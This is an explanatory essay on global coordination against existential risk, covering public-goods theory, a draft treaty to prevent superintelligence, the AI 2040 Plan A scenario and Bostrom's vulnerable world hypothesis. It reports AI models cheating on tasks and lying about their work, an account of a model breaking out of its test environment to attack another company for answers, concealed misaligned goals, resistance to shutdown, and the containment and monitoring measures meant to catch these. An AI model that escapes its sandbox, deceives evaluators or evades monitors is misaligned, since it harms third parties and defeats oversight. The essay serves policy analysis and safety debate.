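# Global coordination against existential risk, before advanced AI and after it

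## Why existential risk is a collective action problem

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence are common examples. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, an early philosophical paper on the subject, distinguished existential risks from disasters that humanity could recover from, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey of the international rules on such risks, applies it to any risk that could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's population.

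Humans have never gone extinct, so nobody can estimate the probability from past frequencies, and the published figures are judgements. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century. AI accounts for about ten percentage points of that and engineered pandemics for about three. Leigh also cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Bostrom thought in 2002 that any figure below 25 per cent for all existential risks together would be misguided, but added that even 1 per cent would deserve serious attention. People normally learn to manage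 a danger by trial and error, but extinction would leave nobody to try again, so governments can only act to prevent it on the basis of uncertain forecasts like these.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A badly aligned system can be dangerous without malice, because people may not correct it in time if it is skilled and autonomous enough. Many different objectives would also give such a system reason to acquire resources and resist being shut down. The concern is greatest for superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. The worst case is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes.

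The claim at issue is that states must coordinate to reduce existential risk both while companies and governments are developing advanced AI and afterwards, if no AI takeover occurs. The condition matters because, after a takeover, AI systems would decide how to handle the remaining risk of war or pandemic, and a treaty between human governments could not lower it. People might keep control because developers solved alignment or because nobody built a system able to take over. In either case, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and governments that distrust one another would remain.

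### Safety as a global public good

Safety from extinction is a global public good. In a review of the book *Why Cooperate?*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) gives the two properties that define such goods: nobody can shut a country out of the benefit, and one country's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the rest. Countries are therefore tempted to free ride, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it. Without a treaty, a government may not do enough to guard even its own citizens against extinction.

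Suppose a measure against engineered pandemics costs 30 and is worth 100 to a world of five states that benefit equally. A state that paid for it alone would spend 30 to receive 20, so none does, and a measure worth more than three times its cost goes unfunded. If the five states split the bill, each would pay 6 and gain 14 overall. But each would do better still if the other four paid 7.5 each and it received its 20 without paying. In general, a state that receives a fifth of the benefit will pay alone only for measures worth more than five times their cost.

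Bostrom concluded that markets may undersupply existential safety and that states should set up a framework for sharing its cost, fairly if possible and unfairly if necessary. He doubted that payments could always persuade reluctant states to join, even when everyone would gain from a treaty with full membership. Payments could fail in the example, where the five states have a surplus of 70 to divide. If each demands 20 in return for signing, the demands total 100 and there is no deal.

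This may seem too pessimistic, because extinction would kill the free riders too. Contributors to the online discussion *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* disagreed about this. One argued that a herder who holds back while others overgraze a shared pasture simply loses, whereas someone who averts extinction alone still comes out far ahead. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture summarises work by the economist Charles Jones that supports this view. In some versions of Jones's model, people now alive would do well to spend 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk even if they placed no value on future generations, and the baseline version gives more than 8 per cent.

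A large, rich state could therefore have selfish reasons to spend a great deal. The reply in the online discussion was that it would still spend less than is best for everyone, and the arithmetic above supports this. Self-interest is also a better motive for spending than for restraint. A state can fund vaccine research even if its rivals do nothing, but it cannot stop another country's AI laboratory by closing its own.

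The idea of a public good may not cover every measure against existential risk. Anomaly warned against applying it to outcomes that some moral theory recommends but that people do not want in common. People clearly want survival in common, but they may not all want a particular measure. A publicly funded shelter saves only the people inside it, and an AI system aligned with one government's wishes may do little to reassure other governments. People also disagree about which existential risks are real, and a state that does not believe in a danger is unlikely to agree to penalties for those who add to it.

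The people with most at stake are not yet born. Bostrom noted in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that even a world state would capture only a small part of the benefit, because most of it goes to later generations. Suppose that the 100 in the example counts only the benefit to people now alive, and that their descendants gain a further 900. A measure that costs 150 would then be well worth taking, but a treaty organisation of all existing states would reject it if its members considered only their present populations. Future people would gladly make up the difference, but they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Agreement between states can therefore solve the collective action problem between countries without solving the one between generations.

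How much the second gap matters depends on ethics. On a strict person-affecting view, where an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, people who never come to exist have lost nothing. Economists also often discount the future. At 5 per cent a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five centuries from now, a conclusion Leigh expected most people to reject. The argument from free riding between countries holds on any of these views because it doesn't depend on the interests of future people.

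Incentives inside each country make the problem worse. In an Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh models the probability of extinction as depending on two stocks, dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Firms and governments gain profit or strategic advantage by adding to dangerous capability, while much of the benefit of better defences goes to rivals and later generations. A government that prevents a catastrophe also has little to show voters for the money. Existing rules have not made up for these weaknesses. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* finds that international law covers several of the hazards, including climate change and nuclear weapons, but usually without clear means of enforcement.

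### How many states have to take part

The amount of cooperation a public good needs depends on how separate contributions combine. Economists had traditionally assumed that they add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Under the best-shot rule, the largest single contribution sets the amount everyone gets, and under the weakest-link rule, the smallest one does. Todd Sandler has also worked with intermediate forms, such as "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution counts most but the others still help. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) sorted global public goods along these lines and included mutual restraint, or "agreeing what states ought not to do".

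| Type of good | What sets the level of safety | Example | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | The largest single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | One capable state or coalition |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Eradicating an infectious disease | Every state |
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Most of the large emitters |
| Mutual restraint | Whether anyone able to do the dangerous thing goes ahead | Nuclear non-proliferation, limits on AI | Every state with the capability |

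Asteroid defence requires the least diplomacy, because one country can build the system and its own benefit may exceed the whole cost. In the earlier example, a state with two fifths of the benefit would gain 40 at a cost of 30, so it would pay without waiting for others. Hirshleifer nonetheless found that underprovision tends to be worse for best-shot goods than for ordinary ones. A single state may well act against an asteroid that is clearly headed for Earth, but when no state's own share of the benefit covers the cost, every capable state has reason to wait for another to pay.

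Eradicating a disease is the opposite case. When the campaign against smallpox began, the disease killed over a million people a year, almost all of them in poor countries. Rich countries gained too, because eradication let them stop using a vaccine that was costly and carried risks. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* recounts that the last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and that success depended on isolating that one patient. A rich country that wants a weakest-link good may therefore have to pay for public health in the poorest country.

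Pandemic control combines the types. Catching an outbreak early depends on the country with the poorest surveillance. Inventing a vaccine is closer to a best shot, since one successful laboratory can serve everybody, and keeping states from building biological weapons requires mutual restraint. Emissions are simpler because they add up. Anomaly remarks that the climate would hardly be affected if Monaco and Montenegro stayed out of an agreement. A large emitter that stays out does real damage but bears only part of it.

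The research group AI Impacts (2016) discussed AI in terms of Barrett's types. It gave nuclear non-proliferation as the standard case of mutual restraint, which is hard to supply because many countries have strong reasons of their own to keep a deterrent. Limits on AI are similar, because states supply them by giving up something that would bring them power. Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish*, a short essay by Ben Harack, instead suggests that AI and biotechnology may pose weakest-link risks, which only the active participation of every major player could avert. The two labels are compatible, because if one reckless developer could endanger everyone, the level of safety depends on the least restrained party. Restraint then matters from every party able to build the dangerous system. For the most advanced AI, the number of such parties is limited by compute (the chips, data centres and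 electricity used to train and run AI), and it will rise if the cost falls.

Hirshleifer found that underprovision is much milder for weakest-link public goods, because a party that shirks reduces its own safety along with everyone else's. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with players who contributed in sequence. As the theory predicted, free riding was least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule. This result may not carry over directly to AI, because a state that breaks an AI agreement may gain a commercial or military lead, while a player who shirks in the experiment only saves a contribution. The state may also sincerely believe that its own system is safe.

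### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a failure that doesn't require selfishness. Several actors sincerely want to do good, and any one of them can take a step that affects everybody. Each estimates the value of the step, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The step therefore happens if the most optimistic estimate is positive, even if the average is negative.

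The danger grows quickly with the number of actors. If the step is harmful and each actor independently has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging it and going ahead, the chance that at least one of *n* actors does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 23 per cent for five actors, 40 per cent for ten, 64 per cent for twenty and 92 per cent for fifty. To keep the overall chance at 5 per cent among twenty actors, each could have no more than about a 1 in 390 chance of error. Actors who share evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are not independent and the overall chance rises more slowly.

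Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The result soon appeared in the open scientific literature, although some suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. Whether or not publication was right, a handful of people decided for everyone. More people are becoming able to make such choices. In an Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh mentions a team that assembled horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA fragments in about six months for roughly US$100,000.

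Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed that actors in this position defer to some degree to the group's judgement, even when their own calculation favours going ahead. They noted that the curse also works in reverse, because when any single party can block a beneficial step, the most pessimistic party decides. An international body that required unanimity to relax any of its rules would have this problem.

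### Two games

Game theorists use two simple games to describe why two rivals may fail to restrain themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Two states that would each gain by arming, whether or not the other arms, end up in an arms race that neither wanted. In a stag hunt, each side does best to show restraint if the other does, and to defect if the other defects. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. A hunter stays if he trusts the others and goes after the hare if he doubts them, which is the right choice if the doubt is justified.

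In a stag hunt, each party needs assurance that the others will hold back, so an agreement with good information may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a party can gain by defecting even when it trusts the others to hold back, so an agreement has to change what the parties gain by breaking it. Barrett (2013) found that the prospect of catastrophe can help here. If countries know for certain where the threshold for a climate catastrophe lies, and the benefits of staying below it are high relative to the costs, treaties can easily coordinate their behaviour. The first condition is hard to meet for AI, since nobody knows at what level of capability an AI takeover becomes possible.

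The game that AI developers are playing depends partly on their beliefs. A government convinced that a rushed superintelligence would destroy everyone, including its maker, does not want to race if its rivals hold back, so it faces a stag hunt. A government that expects the winner to gain lasting dominance at a tolerable risk may want to race whatever the others do. Rivals can also hold different beliefs, and then reassurance will satisfy one side while the other is still tempted to race.

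### The main views

Some researchers and campaigners hold that states must agree on limits before anyone builds superintelligence, because a single misaligned system could end human control everywhere. A related view is that states must coordinate even if AI never takes over, since the owners of obedient AI would still be rivals and might gain new weapons from it. Others doubt that a general agreement will come in time and would rely on a leading coalition or deterrence to restrain rivals. Opponents of centralised control consider a global regime dangerous in itself and expect humanity to be safer with many independent centres of power.

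## The view that states must agree on limits before superintelligence is built

The case for early limits rests on the claim that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, and that developers may build one before anybody does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risk of extinction from AI. The behaviour of a modern AI system comes from an automated training process rather than from programmers writing it line by line. The process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Nobody can tell from the weights how the system will act in an unfamiliar situation, or edit them to give it a chosen goal.

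Developers have not solved easier problems either. Users can still get models to produce material that developers tried to block, and models sometimes cheat at tasks or lie about their work. In July 2026 an OpenAI model taking a difficult hacking test broke out of its test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers. Hugging Face noticed the attack, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, worries more about faults that nobody notices. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argued that a capable system whose goals differed from its developers' might conceal this until it no longer needed to, in which case tests would miss the most dangerous error.

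The argument does not require certainty that things will go wrong. Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far more risk than governments accept elsewhere. Nuclear regulators, for example, take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

A company or country that slowed down alone would lose its lead and leave the danger in place. The same authors estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries alone might last a couple of years before the next developer reached the same point. A halt would therefore have to cover every country able to build a superintelligence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and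 Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace at the 2026 World Economic Forum but doubted whether an international agreement was feasible.

Kokotajlo sees one reason for hope in comparing AI with nuclear weapons. He told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a country's own warheads are very unlikely to explode on it by accident, whereas he thinks AI systems built under present conditions would more likely than not turn on their makers. A president also can't easily use a nuclear arsenal to become a dictator at home, but might use superintelligence to do so. Leaders who came to believe this would be in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so each would do best by cooperating as long as the others did too.

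People who hold this view also want the limits in place early, because once somebody has trained a system that can cause a catastrophe, governments must control every use of it as well as further training. Chips also spread to more owners each year, and governments that understand the military value of superintelligence may start building secret data centres.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty alongside their argument in November 2025. Each member would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from building it. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how close developers can safely get to superintelligence, members would also give up activities that bring it materially closer. Any unauthorised project above the treaty's limits would count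 as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says about its purpose.

An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Its decisions need consensus, and either country can veto what a separate technical body proposes. The head of that body can change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Other powerful states may join the Council later. Council members also pay the regular budget. This arrangement allows some free riding by small countries, but it means that only two governments have to negotiate the treaty.

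The main limits apply to the amount of computation that goes into training a model, counted in arithmetic operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

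These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the draft's proposed limit for new models. People could keep using existing models.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to stay in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that speed, a run on an unmonitored cluster could reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. Someone could reach the upper limit sooner by linking several clusters together.

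Limits on computation weaken over time because researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. If it continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² after a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself. The draft therefore bans research that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to monitor, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it practical here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

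Countries that stay out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one of them still worked towards superintelligence, members could respond with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then with other means of disrupting the project. Every member would have to assist these measures or at least not obstruct them. This goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, which forbids its nuclear-armed members from helping others to get the bomb. India and Pakistan never joined that treaty, and both tested nuclear weapons. The world has survived those failures, but according to the draft it would probably not survive one misaligned superintelligence.

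Members would keep their chips and could still offer AI services and run approved projects under supervision. The proposal also suggests security benefits for countries that join. Members can withhold chips and AI services from a free rider, though not safety from extinction. Withholding them would put strong pressure on a country that imports its chips and much less on one that could learn to make them.

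The authors concede that under the agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could abuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers. They argue that the danger of abuse is worse on the present course, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. They also grant that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, and they warn that the full agreement might no longer suffice if AI methods change before governments adopt it.

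### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a year-by-year story of how governments could handle AI. The project offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, the American government makes good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. Superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

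The central event of the story is a deal between the two countries in 2029. The American president has concluded that the race is out of control and that a pause by the United States alone would give China the lead. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the authors expect China to accept. Chinese leaders would fear a loss of control too, and would be losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement for them. Neither side trusts the other, so the deal has to be worth keeping even for a government that expects its rival to cheat whenever it can.

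According to a short summary of Plan A, each country first declares its data centres and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. The United States and China then take joint control of the supply of new chips. Astral Codex Ten calls this the easy part, because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. The two governments order the designers and manufacturers to sell only to licensed customers, and let each other's inspectors watch. They also trace existing chips and move them into data centres that both sides audit. Plan A estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

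Each country supervises its own companies, with no single global regulator, but the data centres used for training must publish what they do, including their methods and the values they try to give their models. Kokotajlo gave several reasons for requiring publication on Lawfare, a podcast on law and security. Rivals could see who was breaking the rules, and outside scientists could study why a model misbehaved. Companies in other countries could also copy the leaders' methods and catch up, which would keep one company or government from gaining a monopoly. Data centres that only serve customers would not have to publish their users' conversations.

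In the early 2030s, training resumes under a shared ceiling on how capable a model may be. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and people everywhere can use the resulting systems. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates, but they have little real say in decisions.

In the mid-2030s the two countries stop raising the ceiling when AI matches the best human experts in practically every profession. The authors chose this level because such systems could do alignment research but people could probably still contain them. The systems would run in guarded data centres with network connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Models from other companies and countries would monitor everything the systems did and report anything suspicious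 to people. Alexander accepts that these precautions would fail against a superintelligence.

Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade by themselves. He told 80,000 Hours it was plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could do so in a few years. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely. The plan's proposals for the years after 2040 depend on their success.

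Such a deal creates its own danger, because the world would keep building data centres while it was in force. If the deal collapsed, both sides would resume the race with far more compute than they had in 2029. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast and that a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. With a hundred times the compute, a final advance to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 might take five or six weeks.

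The authors propose ensuring that neither side keeps the new compute if the deal breaks down. Data centres built under the deal would contain switches that let either country destroy them. In case someone tampers with the switches, Kokotajlo's Lawfare interview also offers a cruder method, in which the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China could build its own in Canada. Each country could then quickly seize the other's data centres, and the owners would rather wreck the machines than lose them to a rival. The authors call the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction. It would remove much of the gain from a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden advance by a party to an agreement that limits such advances. A government that used the calm years to build up compute and then broke away would be left with roughly what it had at the start.

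The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at between 5 and 20 per cent. By August 2026 Kokotajlo had raised his estimate from 15 to 18 per cent because of the attack on Hugging Face. He also told 80,000 Hours that the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent even if governments carried out the plan. Combining his two estimates implies about a 15 per cent chance that the world both follows Plan A and avoids disaster. The authors recommend the plan because they think the alternatives are worse.

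In the scenario, almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. American voters want regulation for reasons unrelated to China, and Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so slower progress in the United States would slow them too.

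### How long to wait

Both proposals would stop a race to superintelligence, but they differ in what they allow in the meantime.

| | Draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on AI | A ceiling on training compute, below the level of leading models in 2025 | A ceiling on capability that rises to the level of top human experts |
| Research | Bans work that advances general AI | Requires training centres to publish their work |
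| New data centres | Monitored | Built in large numbers, with the means to destroy them |
| Who does most of the alignment research | People | Expert-level AI under guard |
| Length | As long as necessary, possibly decades | About a decade, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |

Scher and colleagues want more time mainly because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they would prepare for a much longer one and let leaders shorten it if research goes well. They do not want to depend on AI to do the research, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and systems that are strong enough may already be dangerous. Developers would also need to know either that the systems were trying to help or that they could get useful work out of systems that were not. The authors think neither is likely to be true,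 and they doubt that anyone could be confident that one was.

The argument for a shorter wait assumes the agreement will not last. Astral Codex Ten calls this the biggest risk of going slowly, because arms control treaties tend to collapse after some years or decades. If this one collapsed before anyone solved alignment, the race would resume and the delay would have achieved little.

Secret projects are another reason to hurry. The team behind the plan calculates that if China hid the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors could not find and used them to develop a military AI, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other actors. The team would like to finish before then. But in its list of further research, it says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

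Ordinary technical progress also makes a long pause harder to enforce. If better chips and methods made it possible to train a dangerous system on a university department's equipment, inspectors could no longer find every machine that mattered. Scher and colleagues share this fear, so they would restrict research. Alexander thinks that stopping such progress completely might require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown, and he would rather use the time available.

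Finally, Alexander counts the dangers that safe AI might remove. Each year of delay is another year in which a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could occur. Toby Ord's estimates imply about seven percentage points of existential risk over the coming century from causes other than AI. Spread evenly, that is 0.07 points a year, or less than one point for a ten-year delay and about three and a half for a fifty-year delay. Even a fifty-year halt would be worthwhile if it lasted and reduced the risk from AI by more than three and a half points. On these figures, the other dangers are a fairly weak reason to hurry, and the main argument for Plan A's timetable is that the agreement is fragile.

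Plan A includes a longer halt as an alternative called Plan S, for "shut it all down". In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, Kokotajlo wrote that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A. One commenter suggested heavily restricting the supply of compute while letting research continue, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another wanted to use a long halt to raise human intelligence, so that smarter people could work on alignment. Kokotajlo replied that this would probably take more than sixty years for most of the population.

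Participants in the same discussion also disagreed about openness in research. A critic argued that most progress in AI has come from researchers who gave their ideas away, and that a plan requiring them to publish would speed up the discovery of a method that works on modest hardware. This critic wanted penalties for spreading new methods, and wanted China and the United States to station officials permanently in each other's laboratories. Someone replied that both governments would then learn of any such method and could each use it in secret. Kokotajlo was open to tighter restrictions but feared that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Both approaches leave some danger, because publication gives dangerous knowledge to more people and secrecy leaves it with the two governments that have the most compute and the most to gain from cheating.

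### What should end an agreement

Governments may hesitate to sign an agreement if they cannot tell when their obligations under it will end. In a July 2026 workshop paper, Finke examined how earlier treaties dealt with this in eight cases, including the main nuclear treaties, the Paris Agreement on climate change and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War. None defines what would count as success and so end the treaty. They mostly set out how a country may leave before the goal is reached.

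Governments might want to limit AI because they fear extinction, engineered pandemics, mass unemployment or military systems that undermine nuclear deterrence. They could agree on the same limits for different reasons and then disagree about when to lift them. For example, a government worried only about misalignment would relax the rules once researchers had solved it, while one that feared a rival's obedient AI would still want them.

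Finke distinguishes conditions for relaxing the limits from conditions for ending the agreement, and expects the limits to rise in steps. He judges possible conditions by four standards: how well they reflect the true level of risk, whether everyone can see when the parties have met them, whether they leave states enough freedom that they will sign, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar. He gives the most weight to reflecting the true risk and the least to precedent.

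No condition does well on all four. A fixed end date is clear and familiar, but it could arrive before AI is safe, and companies could spend the last years preparing to race again. A period without serious AI accidents is easy to observe, but governments may learn little from it about more powerful systems, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. Finke considers progress in safety research and in society's readiness the most accurate guide. However, experts disagree on how much progress would be enough, and companies with money at stake would try to satisfy only the literal terms of any test. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on conditions of this kind: years of success on alignment problems, an expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

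Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. If no outsider could develop advanced AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

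A disagreement between the parties would have opposite effects under the two proposals. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, changes need the consent of both the United States and China, so the more cautious government could keep the limits in place long after they had stopped being useful. Under Finke's proposal, the agreement ends unless the parties agree to continue, so a government that wants to race can end it by refusing. States are probably more willing to sign an agreement that they can leave, but seven years is short if alignment takes decades.

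### Objections to Plan A

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay published soon after the scenario, argues that Plan A is only half an agreement because it explains in detail how the two countries would watch each other and how each could destroy the other's data centres, but says very little about how they would decide which kinds of AI to allow. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators approve the method, but American regulators want to ban it because they could no longer test a model fully before its release. The American president telephones Xi Jinping, who, after some shouting and threats, agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The essay objects that agreements exist to replace this sort of bargaining with rules, and that a government would be unlikely to accept a switch that could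 cripple its economy without knowing how the two sides would settle disputes before anyone used it.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to prescribe and would welcome a better procedure. Even without one, he thought, openness and the threat of mutual destruction would be better than the present race. The critic answered that the gap in the plan would make governments less likely to sign. A country whose economy relied less on AI chips might destroy everyone's data centres to gain an advantage, and an unstable leader might do it for no good reason. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air, but no comparable signal shows that a rival is close to superintelligence. Governments would have only the opinions of experts, who often disagree.

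These are substantial objections to the plan as it stands, though one change would partly address them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also leaves the United States and China to settle their disputes between themselves, but it keeps the existing limits in force until they do. Plan A could adopt the same rule for its ceiling. The rule would not help with a new method like the one in the episode, which might make AI more dangerous without exceeding any existing limit.

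The critic also doubts that China would want the deal. The United States leads in AI models by perhaps eight months, but China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies. China's leaders may not expect to fall further behind, or may doubt that a gap of a few months could be decisive. The plan's author granted that this would weaken the case for China to sign, but added that it would strengthen the case for the United States, since the side that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. This reply assumes that at least one side knows it is behind. If each government expects to win, neither has much reason to accept a tie, unless it also fears losing control of its own AI.

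The essay's remaining objection concerns surveillance. Plan A would put nearly all AI computation in places where governments could physically read it, at a time when people would use AI for business, politics and personal advice. The plan includes a promise not to store some users' data, but the full guarantee would cover only up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A weaker guarantee that applies only some of the time would cover up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion would have no such protection. If the world reached those caps, about one millionth of its AI compute would have the full guarantee. The plan would also ban the release of more advanced models that people can run on their own machines. The critic sees nothing that would stop governments from dropping the privacy rules and keeping the rest of the plan.

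The author who replied thought that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would control the leading AI. He was willing to extend the privacy guarantee and drop the ban on releasing models, and believed the plan would still work reasonably well. Another participant argued that for any plan that spreads power widely, there is a similar plan in which the governments that carry it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would always prefer the second. Kokotajlo's side answered that a group of governments, some of them democracies, would still be far less dangerous than a single dictator.

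A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement questioned whether private companies would still own the leading AI by then. A US government alarmed enough to make this deal with China might take over its AI companies, and American law already gives it some powers to do so. The plan relies on many companies in several countries to keep power from concentrating. If both governments nationalised their AI industries, they could still inspect each other's data centres, but their citizens would lose much of the protection against concentrated power.

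## The view that coordination is still needed if no takeover occurs

Some people think states must keep coordinating even if no AI takeover occurs. Some of them fear a sudden disaster, caused by a new weapon or by an owner of powerful AI who attacks first. Others expect competition to cause humans to gradually lose control of the future, even if nobody attacks.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

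The most general argument for continued coordination does not depend on AI. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and it could not uninvent one if it did.

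He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today, and more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined.

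This threshold is well short of extinction. Bostrom chose it because he thinks a disaster on that scale would already justify drastic measures, and he defines a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe. Someone could therefore accept the main version and still expect humanity to recover.

The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's term for the present world order. It has three parts:

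- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
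- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technology is so destructive and easy to use that a few malicious people are enough | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
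| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so | "Safe first strike": the nuclear power that attacks first escapes retaliation |
| 2b | A great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up | "Worse global warming": emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the Earth into strange matter |

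Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

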